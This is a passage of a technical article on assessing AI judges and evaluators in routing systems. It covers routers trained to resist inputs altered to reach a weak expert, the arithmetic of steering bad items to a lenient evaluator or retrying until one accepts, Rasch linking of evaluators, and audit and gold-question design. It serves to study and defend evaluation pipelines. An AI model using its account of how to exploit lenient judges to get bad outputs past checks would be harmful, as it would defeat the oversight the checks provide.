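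loss = ordinary loss + ν × the largest change in the router's score gaps that a small alteration could cause

The score gaps are the differences between the router's score for one expert and its scores for the others. The penalty is large if a small alteration could change these gaps a lot, so training favours a router whose choices are stable. The developer sets ν, which determines how much stability matters relative to ordinary accuracy, and decides how large an alteration can be and still count as small.

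One test used pictures from 100 categories, a main model and three simulated experts. The third expert knew only a few categories. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Router | Unaltered pictures | Pictures altered to reach the weak expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 13.4% |
| Worst-case training | 67.0% | 64.8% |

The defended router is 5.8 points worse when nobody interferes and 51.4 points better when someone does. On these figures, it performs better overall once people steer more than about 10% of the inputs. Its loss on unaltered inputs was much smaller in the other two tests. Both routers had the same error when predicting house prices, and the defended one scored 43.9 at finding objects in photographs, compared with 44.4 for the undefended one.

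The protection covers only small alterations. Rewriting a post in another language is a large change, and a good router should send the new version to a different expert. The method also leaves the experts unchanged, so a weak expert still judges the items it receives poorly.

### One bad item and three evaluators

Suppose a system has three evaluators that wrongly accept a certain kind of bad item 2%, 5% and 40% of the time. The first is the specialist who normally receives such items. A person who can choose any evaluator picks the third and succeeds 40% of the time. The table compares several rules, assuming that the evaluators' errors are independent.

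| Rule | Accepted if nobody steers | Accepted if someone steers | Evaluations per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist by default | 2% | 40% | 1 |
| 50% cap on each evaluator | 3.5% | 22.5% | 1 |
| Uniform random choice | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| Majority of all three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3 |
| All three must accept | 0.04% | 0.04% | 3 |

Under the cap, an item that nobody steers is equally likely to go to either of the two strictest evaluators. Someone who steers can at best get an equal chance of either of the two most lenient ones. Choosing uniformly at random gives the average of the three rates, (2 + 5 + 40) / 3, or about 16%.

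Here, choosing evaluators uniformly at random makes the system eight times as likely to accept a bad item that nobody was steering. It beats the specialist rule only if people successfully steer more than 36% of the bad items. The 50% cap beats the specialist rule once that share exceeds about 8%, and beats uniform random choice until it reaches 64%. An operator who suspects some steering but has no evidence that it is common should therefore probably prefer a cap.

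Random assignment also loses much of its value if people can keep trying. With a new random evaluator and an independent verdict each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.157)⁵ ≈ 57%

which is worse than giving the person a free choice once. Sending every attempt to the evaluator that judged the first one would reduce this to about 41%, if that evaluator still reached a fresh verdict each time. Storing the first verdict and applying it to later copies would keep it at 16%. That is easy for identical copies, but much harder when someone rewords the item, or when authors take a rejected paper to a different conference.

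Requiring all three evaluators to accept removes the benefit of finding a lenient one, since the strict ones still have to agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of acceptance is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0004

or 0.04%, and even five attempts raise it to only 0.2%. Real evaluators share many errors. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, and there is similar evidence from peer review. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight AI models review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two and a half to three human reviewers would. All eight reviews together still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified.

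This rule depends less on independence than one might infer from the 0.04%, though. It never accepts more bad items than its strictest evaluator, which rejects 98% of them, so the chance of accepting a bad item can't exceed 2% even if the three evaluators' errors overlap as much as possible.

Good items also have to satisfy every evaluator. If each of the three wrongly rejects 10% of good items, independently of the others, together they reject 27%. An evaluator who doesn't understand a specialised item may be more than 10% likely to reject it wrongly, so good items on narrow topics would be rejected most often. On the same assumptions as the 27% figure, a majority vote would reject only 2.8% of good items and accept 2.8% of bad ones.

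Both panel rules need three evaluations for every item. That may be practical for AI judges on a small slice, but AAAI could hardly triple the work of 24,854 reviewers. Where evaluators are scarce, it makes more sense to cap the probability of each match and use the full panel only for slices where a wrongful acceptance would do serious harm.

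## Comparing evaluators that never judge the same items

Panel members judge the same items, so an operator can easily see which member is harshest. In a mixture, the operator can rarely make that comparison. Suppose one pool of raters gives an average score of 7.2 out of 10, and a second pool, which sees different items, gives an average of 6.1. The first pool may be lenient, which would be a coverage gap, or it may have received better items. The operator can't tell which from the scores alone, even by collecting more of them.

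### Why more scores do not help

The simplest model of a score is

score = quality of the item − severity of the evaluator

or x = q − s. Take any explanation of the data, meaning a quality for every item and a severity for every evaluator. Now choose any constant c and add it to every quality and every severity in the second pool. That pool's scores become

(q + c) − (s + c) = q − s

which is what they were before. The first pool's scores don't change either, because the pools have no items or evaluators in common. Every explanation therefore has infinitely many rivals that fit the scores equally well but disagree about which pool is harsher.

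In the example, the pools could be equally severe and the first pool's items 1.1 points better, or the items could be equally good and the second pool's raters 1.1 points harsher. The second pool could even have items that are 2 points better and raters who are 3.1 points harsher. Collecting more scores, however many, would make the estimate of the 1.1-point gap more precise but wouldn't show how much of it is due to severity. Random errors in the scores don't change this, because they are added to q − s, which stays the same.

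### Evaluators and items as a network

The verdicts can be drawn as a network, with a dot for every evaluator and every item, and a line for every verdict. If the quality of one item rises by c, its scores stay the same only if the severity of every evaluator who judged it also rises by c. The quality of every other item those evaluators judged must then rise by c too, and so on along the lines. If the network is connected, meaning that a path leads from any dot to any other, all the qualities and severities must shift by the same amount, which is harmless because only differences in quality and severity matter. If the network is in separate pieces, each piece can shift by a different amount without changing the scores, so the scores can't be used to compare one piece with another.

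Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, gives a very small example with four people and four test questions, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Person B | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Person C | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Person D | – | – | 0 | 1 |

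Here the people are like the items in a mixture and the questions are like evaluators, with difficulty in place of severity. All four people got one of their two questions right, so they seem equally able. But C and D are more able than A and B if questions 3 and 4 were harder, and less able if those questions were easier.

Comparisons between pairs of answers, like those used to train reward models, have the same problem. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) describes a judge who compares items 1, 2 and 3 only with one another, and items 4, 5 and 6 only with one another. Raising the first three scores by the same amount and lowering the other three by the same amount would fit the judge's choices equally well. Other judges can connect the two groups by comparing items from one with items from the other.

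A network can be connected with few verdicts. If each judge in a competition sees five posters, every new judge has to repeat at least one poster already in the network and can add up to four new ones, so ten judges are enough to connect 40 posters. *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018) adds the practical requirement that the design stay connected however many judges turn up.

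A network can also be disconnected without anyone noticing. Linacre warns that raters who are supposed to change partners between sessions sometimes don't, and recommends analysing the first ratings as soon as they arrive, while there is still time to collect others. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for UK physicians. The full data were connected, but the marks from one pair of exam sittings alone formed 19 disconnected groups. An operator who studies one month or one topic at a time could have the same problem.

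### The many-facet Rasch model

Real scores are rarely simple differences. Scales have a top and a bottom, and the step from 9 to 10 may be harder to earn than the step from 4 to 5. Educational testing often uses the many-facet Rasch model instead. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes this as a class of models that add raters, tasks and scoring criteria to an older model with only examinees and questions. A common version is

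ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that the evaluator gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The other terms are:

- θ, the quality of the item.
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion. High marks for accuracy may be harder to get than high marks for grammar.
- α, the severity of the evaluator.
- τₖ, the extra difficulty of the step from score k − 1 to score k.

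All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose an evaluator either passes or fails an item, θ is 1, and δ and τ are 0. An evaluator with a severity of 0 passes the item 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a severity of 1 and 27% for a severity of 2. Unlike a Dawid–Skene model, this model doesn't assume that each item has a correct score, so it can describe evaluators who just have higher or lower standards.

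The proof above also applies to this model. Quality and severity enter the formula only as θ − α, so adding the same constant to every quality and severity value in one pool doesn't change the result.

Even in a connected network, the scores can fail to show how much better one group of items is than another. Linacre describes Olympic skating scores on a scale from 0 to 60, in which the best five performances received only 58s and 59s and none of the other 75 received more than 58. Every judge had scored every performance, so the network was connected. The scores show that the top five were better but not by how much, because no judge scored any of the other performances above any of the top five. Linacre did not notice this for ten years, although the data were one of the standard examples for a Rasch program. Pass-or-fail evaluators would create the same gap if they all passed every item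 in one group and failed every item in another.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe towards everyone. Their model relaxes both assumptions but has many more quantities to estimate.

### Using linking items

Linking items repair the network by giving both pools something to judge in common. Return to the pools that averaged 7.2 and 6.1, and suppose both now score the same 40 items. The first pool scores them 0.8 points higher on average, and the differences on individual items have a standard deviation of 1.5. Since the items are the same, the 0.8 can't come from their quality. Its standard error is

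1.5 / √40 ≈ 0.24

so the difference in severity is probably between 0.3 and 1.3 points. The best estimate is that severity accounts for 0.8 of the original gap of 1.1 and quality for the other 0.3. If all differences in severity were equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 85% chance that severity explains more than half of the gap. The 0.3 left for quality is too close to its margin of error to show that the first pool's items were better at all. Halving the standard error would take 160 linking items.

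This calculation assumes that the 40 items went to a representative selection of raters in each pool. If the second pool's harshest rater scored all of them, the result would reflect that rater's severity, not the pool's. It also helps if raters can't tell which items are linking items, since they might judge those more carefully.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI system, which human reviewers had scored in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in late May and scored about half of each later batch. The second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below the first's in the same batches. Over the whole period, the average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month. The system had apparently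 improved, but the second reviewer's harsher scoring hid the improvement.

The two reviewers could be compared within a batch without scoring the same recordings, as long as neither got systematically harder interviews. The comparison over time is less secure, because if both reviewers had become more lenient at the same rate, the scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. The original proof applies here too, with months in place of pools. Rescoring some old recordings would help, provided the reviewers didn't remember them.

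### How many linking items, and who should judge them

Evaluators who share no items can be connected indirectly, through other evaluators whose items overlap with theirs. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 raters scored four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first, forming a loop.

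A ring like this connects all the raters but compares distant ones poorly, because errors build up at every step. If the differences between neighbours had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example, the comparison between raters on opposite sides of the ring would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, which is too large to be useful on a ten-point scale. The music raters answered several questions about each piece, which would have reduced the error. If all 99 raters had scored the same 40 pieces instead, the standard error for any two of them would be 0.24.

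DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, reached a similar conclusion about common sets. When only some examinees had more than one rater, errors were smallest if every rater scored the same linking set. When every examinee had two raters, it was slightly better for raters to share many examinees with two colleagues than one examinee with each of many colleagues. The first result is more relevant here because most mixtures give most items a single verdict.

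The number of linking items needed depends on what the operator wants to know. In simulations, Wind and Jones (*The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, 2018) found that the size of the linking set hardly affected estimates of examinees' ability. Estimates of the raters were also fairly robust, but more sensitive to small sets. An operator looking for a lenient evaluator should therefore allow for more linking items than one who only wants to rank examinees.

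*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) simulated two tests that had different examinees but shared some raters and tasks. A rater who works on both tests can link them just as a shared item can. Linacre had earlier suggested using at least five common raters and five common tasks, but gave no reason. Uto counted a link as accurate if its errors were about as small as they would be if the tests' populations did not differ.

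| Examinees | Tasks | Raters | Ratings missing | Common raters plus common tasks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 90% | 12 |

These totals are minimums, and not every combination that reached them was enough. Small changes in the severity of some common raters and the difficulty of some common tasks raised the requirement by one or two. A large mixture in which each item gets one verdict would have far more missing ratings than any of these cases, so it would probably need more links.

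Uto's method also shows why it is dangerous to trust a program's output without checking the network of links. The program starts with an assumption about how severe raters and how able examinees typically are. When there are too few links, the results fall back on that assumption, but the program still prints an estimate for everyone.

Two other studies support using more than the minimum overlap between evaluators. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* examined medical examiners who had all scored the same four videos. Adjustments to students' scores based on only two of the videos had an average correlation of 0.85 with adjustments based on all four, and they depended on which two the researchers chose. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) compared ways of assigning raters to examinees. Nested designs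 give each set of raters its own examinees, just as a mixture with fixed territories gives each evaluator its own inputs. These designs produced biased results for examinees with the harshest or most lenient raters. Spiral designs, which rotate raters among examinees, were surprisingly robust.

Researchers can still identify lenient and harsh raters in an incomplete design, where each rater scores only some of the performances. Wind and Jones (2019), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, detected both types of rater in simulated data with three kinds of overlap between raters, including a spiral design and a common set of performances.

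### Rasch studies of AI judges

Linking AI judges is much cheaper than linking people, since every judge can score every item. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 judges from four providers, at a cost of about $460 for 110,571 calls. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each of them three times. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. (The provider had withdrawn the twelfth in the meantime.)

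On the Brazilian scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points lower. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores does not change their correlation with the human scores, so an operator who chose judges by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point gap. On the English essays, the difference between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays, while two trained human raters differed by 1% at most.

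The Rasch model fitted these scores badly. Its usual fit statistic, infit, should be close to 1, but the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Low values mean the scores were more predictable than the model implies, probably because a judge's five sub-scores for an essay tended to rise and fall together. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a description and checked the findings on severity against plain averages, which are a fair comparison here because every judge scored the same essays. In a mixture with few linking items, an operator would depend much more on the model.

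A new version of a judge needs new links because its severity can change. Severity shifted in all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested, and scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also linked the judges to the human scale by subtracting from each judge's scores their average difference from the human scores. With ten linking essays, this reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167. More essays helped little, reducing it to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Correcting for severity makes averages comparable, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. With 100 linking essays, it wrongly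 failed 10% but also wrongly passed 16%.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed nine AI models on a scale built from the answers of 11,143 people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. The people and the models answered the same ten questions about each comment, and the paper compared their severity on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. The paper calls this low severity, because a comment needs less to receive a high hate score, although in everyday terms such a rater is strict. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to call comments hateful less readily.

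The rating scale worked poorly for the models on the most serious questions, which asked about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The estimated thresholds between answers were in the wrong order, so "strongly agree" could have a lower threshold than "agree". The models still agreed closely with one another on most questions, so their agreement did not reveal this problem.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found a better fit, but the human and AI judges disagreed about quality. They had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had also rated, then fitted one statistical model to the human scores and another to the AI scores. The standardised errors had standard deviations of 1.02 and 1.03, close to the expected 1. But after adjustment for severity, the human and AI estimates of a summary's quality had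 a correlation of only 0.37. With just the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges, the correlation was 0.69. Adjusting for severity cannot remove the remaining disagreement, because it is about which summaries were good.

### Strict on one topic, lenient on another

A single correction for each evaluator works only if the evaluator is equally severe on everything. Suppose that 36 of the 40 linking items in the earlier example are everyday questions and four are medical. The second pool is 1 point harsher than the first on everyday questions and 1 point more lenient on medical ones. The average difference is

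(36 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 40 = 0.8

as before. An operator who adds 0.8 to all of the second pool's scores nearly fixes the everyday ones. Its medical scores, which were already 1 point too high by the first pool's standard, are now 1.8 points too high. The correction has made the coverage gap worse.

If severity depends on the topic, the operator needs linking items within each topic, because the proof applies to each topic separately. When the pools share no medical items, adding the same constant to the quality of all the second pool's medical items and to its severity on them changes no scores. Linking items on everyday questions don't help, and neither does a rater who works in both pools but judges everyday questions in one and medical questions in the other.

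The evidence suggests that a reviewer's severity often varies from question to question. Zhang and Esposito's second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than the first on delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation. That reviewer was also more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews, while the first flagged them in 5.0%. The gap was largest on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and almost disappeared on questions of fact, such as whether the video froze.

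The severity of AI judges varies too. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 126 combinations of a model and a group mentioned in the comments, and in 82 of them the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. All nine models were more inclined to find hate in comments about Muslims, and most were less inclined to find it in comments about gay people. Sunkavalli found that asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores for the same essays changed the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations. An operator who changes the scoring instructions should therefore link the judges again.

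Linking every topic requires many items, since ten topics at 40 items each need 400. With only the four medical items in the example, the standard error of the medical difference would be 0.75 points, and correcting for the estimated difference would on average add more error than it removed unless the true difference was larger than 0.75 points. More flexible models, such as the one Mignemi and colleagues propose, can describe severity that varies between items, but they can't replace the missing verdicts. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* notes that such biases are hard to detect when most performances get only one or two ratings. The choice of method matters somewhat, though. In the simulations in *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023), many-facet Rasch models revealed this kind of bias more readily than generalizability theory, an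 older method that divides the variation in scores among its sources.

Even perfect overlap within each topic can't show whether a medical answer that scores 7 is as good as an everyday answer that scores 7, because all the evaluators could be harsher on medicine by the same amount. It does show which pool is harsher on medical answers. That is enough for an operator who wants to find a lenient evaluator, but not for one who wants to compare a model's performance across topics.

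Linking items also require people to judge material outside their specialty. If a general pool can only guess at medical answers, the average difference between its scores and the specialists' scores does not measure how their standards differ. The operator should first check that the two pools rank the linking items in roughly the same order.

### When random assignment is enough

An operator can also compare pools that share no items, if chance decides which pool gets each one. The two sets of items then have the same quality on average, apart from luck, and any larger gap between the pools' scores comes from severity. In the language of the proof, random assignment fixes the constant c by making the average qualities equal. This depends on several assumptions:

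1. Only chance decides which pool judges an item. If raters can skip hard items, or authors can steer theirs, the sets may differ in quality.
2. The sets are large enough for their average quality to be nearly equal.
3. Both pools work in the same period and under the same instructions, so that neither a change in the items nor a change in standards affects only one of them.
4. The operator draws conclusions only about the mix of items that the pools received. To compare severity on medical items, chance has to divide the medical items, and the operator has to compare those scores separately.

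When nobody planned for random assignment, assuming its result afterwards is partly arbitrary and will help some examinees and hurt others. Linacre describes two such assumptions for data in separate pieces. One is that examinees in each piece are equally able on average because they were assigned to judges at random. The other is that the judges are equally lenient on average because they were assigned at random and had the same training. The second looks especially weak for AI judges, since Sunkavalli gave all 12 judges the same instructions and they still differed by 219 points.

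Random assignment usually needs more items than linking, because differences in item quality add noise. If scores within each pool have a standard deviation of 2, each pool needs about 142 items to match the standard error of 0.24 that 40 shared items gave. But those items need a verdict anyway, so random assignment requires no extra verdicts, whereas linking with 40 items requires 40.

The main drawback of random assignment is that some items go to a less suitable evaluator. The general pool's verdict on a medical answer may be the only one it gets. When a medical answer serves as a linking item, the specialist judges it too, and the operator can act on the specialist's verdict.

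## Finding gaps with audits and second judgements

Linking items can show that one evaluator is harsher than another, but not which of them is right. To find that out, an operator has to audit the evaluators by checking a sample of their verdicts against a better judgement. Even a large audit can miss a coverage gap, because few of its items may come from the slice with the gap.

### How many items an audit needs

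Suppose an evaluator gets a share p of the items in a slice wrong. An audit of n items from that slice finds no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after an audit with no errors

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from a count of zero that a treatment is harmless.

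If a random audit of 3,000 items finds no errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate is 0.1%. But if a slice has 1% of the traffic, the audit contains only about 30 items from it, so the upper bound for that slice is 10%. An operator could truthfully report no errors in 3,000 items while one evaluator gets almost a tenth of its slice wrong.

False acceptance rates need even larger audits, because only bad items can be falsely accepted. If 10% of the items in that slice are bad, the audit contains about three. An evaluator that rejects all three could still have a false acceptance rate as high as 63%. Lowering that bound to 10% would take about 30 bad items, and a random audit would need 30,000 items to find them.

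This arithmetic can change a study's conclusions. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a paper on liver cancer, started with 981 candidate markers that had not appeared in samples of normal tissue. Under one criterion, the samples were large enough to support that absence for only eight.

### Sampling by slice

The solution that takes less work is to draw a set number of items from each slice. In an audit of 3,000, the operator might take 300 from the 1% slice and 2,700 from everything else. If the 300 contain no errors, the upper bound on the small slice's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the estimate for the rest is almost as precise as before.

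The small slice now makes up 10% of the audit but only 1% of the traffic, so the operator has to weight each slice's error rate by its share of traffic, as in the first section's accuracy formula.

Suppose the audit finds 60 errors among the 300 items and 54 among the 2,700, or rates of 20% and 2%. Dividing all 114 errors by 3,000 gives 3.8%, but the correct overall estimate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%.

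Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, show how much an audit's result depends on the choice of sample. Their system writes database queries to answer questions, and an AI judge decides whether each query does what the question asked. They first checked 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had wrongly flagged 148 of the 192 good ones, and its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.04, barely better than chance. On 200 queries chosen at random, which reflect the judge's ordinary work rather than its hard cases, kappa was 0.42.

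Sampling flagged items is a good way to find wrongful rejections. But a lenient evaluator's errors are among the items it accepted, so an audit limited to flags, complaints or appeals will miss most of them.

An audit should also test the decision that the verdicts feed into. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had an AI judge score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers. Picking the answer the judge scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given. Training algorithms like GRPO also compare answers to the same prompt, so the lower correlation is probably the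 better guide to how well a judge would work in training, although Landesberg did not test this.

### Items with known answers

The operator can mix items with known answers, often called gold questions, into an evaluator's normal work. Gold questions measure accuracy directly and can cover any slice for which someone can write them. The operator can also use them to test false acceptance without waiting for bad items to turn up, by planting errors in correct answers.

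Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers can collectively identify gold questions and take more care over them, which makes the questions useless as a check. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) adds that questions from a small pool soon repeat. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 400 items would get 20 gold questions, and a slice with 5% of the traffic would get one of them unless the operator sampled by slice.

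Gold questions also tend to be clear-cut, because their answers have to be beyond dispute. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects questions with highly certain answers. This makes sense for detecting careless raters, but a rater could pass every such question and still judge borderline cases poorly. Planted errors have a similar weakness, since an evaluator may catch a changed number but miss the subtler mistakes that a real policy makes.

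### Random second judgements

A second evaluator can judge a random sample of live items without seeing the first evaluator's verdicts. Nobody has to write test items, and the sample can include kinds of input that nobody anticipated. These items can also serve as linking items.

The drawback is that disagreement reveals only some of the errors. For yes-or-no verdicts,

disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

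where e₁ and e₂ are the two evaluators' error rates and b is the share of items that both get wrong. Very different pairs of evaluators can disagree equally often:

| First evaluator wrong | Second evaluator wrong | Both wrong | They disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

If two evaluators disagree on 10% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Both rates could still be high, because shared mistakes don't cause disagreement. Two evaluators that always make the same mistakes would never disagree, even if they were wrong on most inputs.

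Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had been independent and similarly accurate, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. An operator who treated unanimity as proof would have missed 29 errors.

The second evaluator also has to be competent in the slice. When Liu, Wu and Fang compared their original judge with a stronger one, the two disagreed on 154 of the 234 queries, and the stronger one was right on 142 of those. Combining the two gave worse results than using the stronger judge alone. A split this lopsided is useful in an audit because it shows that one judge needs replacing, but an operator can see it only after someone has checked which judge was right in each disagreement.

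### Expert relabelling

Experts can settle disagreements between two ordinary evaluators and find errors that both make, but they are too slow and expensive to check many inputs. An operator may therefore want to send them only the disagreements, which would leave the shared errors undiscovered.

An audit works better if it also includes a random sample of agreements. Suppose two evaluators judge 1,000 medical answers and disagree on 100. An expert reviews all 100 and finds that the first evaluator was wrong on 60, which suggests an error rate of 6%. The expert also reviews 60 of the 900 agreements and finds that both evaluators were wrong on six. Scaled up to all 900, that is about 90 shared errors, which raises the first evaluator's estimated error rate to 15%. With a sample of only 60, the number of shared errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 185, but reviewing only the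 disagreements would have found none of them.

Reference answers written by experts can also be wrong. Liu, Wu and Fang ran four AI judges on 106 questions from BIRD, a public benchmark with expert-written reference queries. The judges flagged 65 queries, and the researchers concluded that 27 of those contained real mistakes. One question was about 2 September 1998, but the reference query looked up 20 August 1997. An independent annotator who did not know the researchers' labels confirmed 23 of the 27. An operator who scored evaluators against the original reference queries would have penalised an evaluator for correctly rejecting the faulty ones.

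### Using an audit to choose judges

A labelled audit can also show which evaluator should replace a weak one. The routing method of Zhu and colleagues uses an audit to decide which judges to call on each slice. They run every candidate judge on all the labelled items, then use a quarter of the items to fit the predictions, a quarter to choose judges, and half for the final test. The procedure builds a common panel by adding judges one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the squared error of the predictions. It stops when no remaining judge would reduce that error by more than 0.005. It then repeats the search within each slice, keeping the common panel fixed.

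Because this measures what a judge adds to those already chosen, an exact copy adds nothing. Adding four copies of one judge to the pool for LLMBar, the set of paired answers described earlier, did not change the results. With the same copies added, the squared error of a method that called every judge and weighted each by its estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

As the first section described, choosing judges by slice reached 73.3% accuracy on LLMBar, higher than the best single judge or the flat panel, which called every judge on every item. But a trained formula that combined all the verdicts had a lower squared error than the chosen judges in nine of ten comparisons, and the same error in the tenth. The table shows five of the ten comparisons.

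| Task | Chosen judges | Flat panel | Trained formula, all judges | Judges called (chosen, all) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar | 0.188 | 0.212 | 0.180 | 3.5, 7 |
| Jailbreak safety | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.107 | 2.3, 7 |
| Reasoning in school mathematics | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.196 | 2.9, 7 |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 1.8, 7 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 1.7, 5 |

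An operator who can make every call should therefore probably do so and train a formula to combine the verdicts. The flat panel is a weak comparison because it looks up how often the label was positive for each combination of verdicts, rather than taking a vote. Seven two-way verdicts have 128 possible combinations, and only about 418 labelled items were available to estimate those rates. This shortage of data may explain the flat panel's poor result on LLMBar as much as bad judges do.

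Audits of this size also don't identify specialists reliably. Even the specialists that recurred most appeared in only five or six of ten random divisions of the LLMBar data. With half as many labels, accuracy stayed about the same, but only about a quarter of the calls matched between the plans made with the full and halved sets of labels. Zhu and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping the specialists that recur and collecting more labels before relying on the others.

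Their method works only if the system can recognise a slice before it calls the judge. "Unsafe answers" can't be a slice, because nobody knows which answers are unsafe until someone has judged them, so in their safety test the researchers used a slice of answers that a lightweight classifier marked as unsafe. For LLMBar they used the benchmark's own labels, which record how its creators made each misleading answer. Live traffic has no such labels, so an operator would have to train a classifier to guess them. Each wrong guess could send an item to the wrong specialist, so the 73.3% may be optimistic for a live system.

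### Slices that nobody declared

An audit by slice can find gaps only in slices that someone thought to list. Slice discovery methods look for others automatically. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes the usual steps:

1. Turn each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers.
2. Shorten the lists, if necessary.
3. Group the items into clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by how badly the model performs on them.

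*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice's error rate to exceed the average by a set margin and its items to be similar enough for a person to see what they have in common. *Domino* (2022) gives the example of a program that is meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but may learn to look for the drains doctors use to treat them. It then fails on healthy lungs with a drain and collapsed lungs without one, two slices that few people would have thought to list.

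These methods need correct labels to find an evaluator's errors. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023) had none, so it used the combined labels of several labelling sources instead. The resulting slices show where one source differs from the rest, so errors that all the sources share remain hidden, as they do with second judgements.

Searching many small clusters for the worst one also produces false alarms, as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns. Suppose an evaluator is wrong on 5% of items everywhere, and the operator examines 50 clusters of 20 items each. There is a 55% chance that at least one cluster will show an error rate of 20% or more by luck alone.

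The description of a cluster can also mislead. The badly judged answers in a cluster might all concern children's medicine, yet the evaluator may judge children's medicine well overall. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), this happens often, because the methods search for failures rather than complete categories. The operator should treat each discovered slice as a guess, collect new items that fit its description and audit those. If the problem persists, the slice can go on the declared list, provided the system can recognise it in advance.

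### Calibration across overlapping groups

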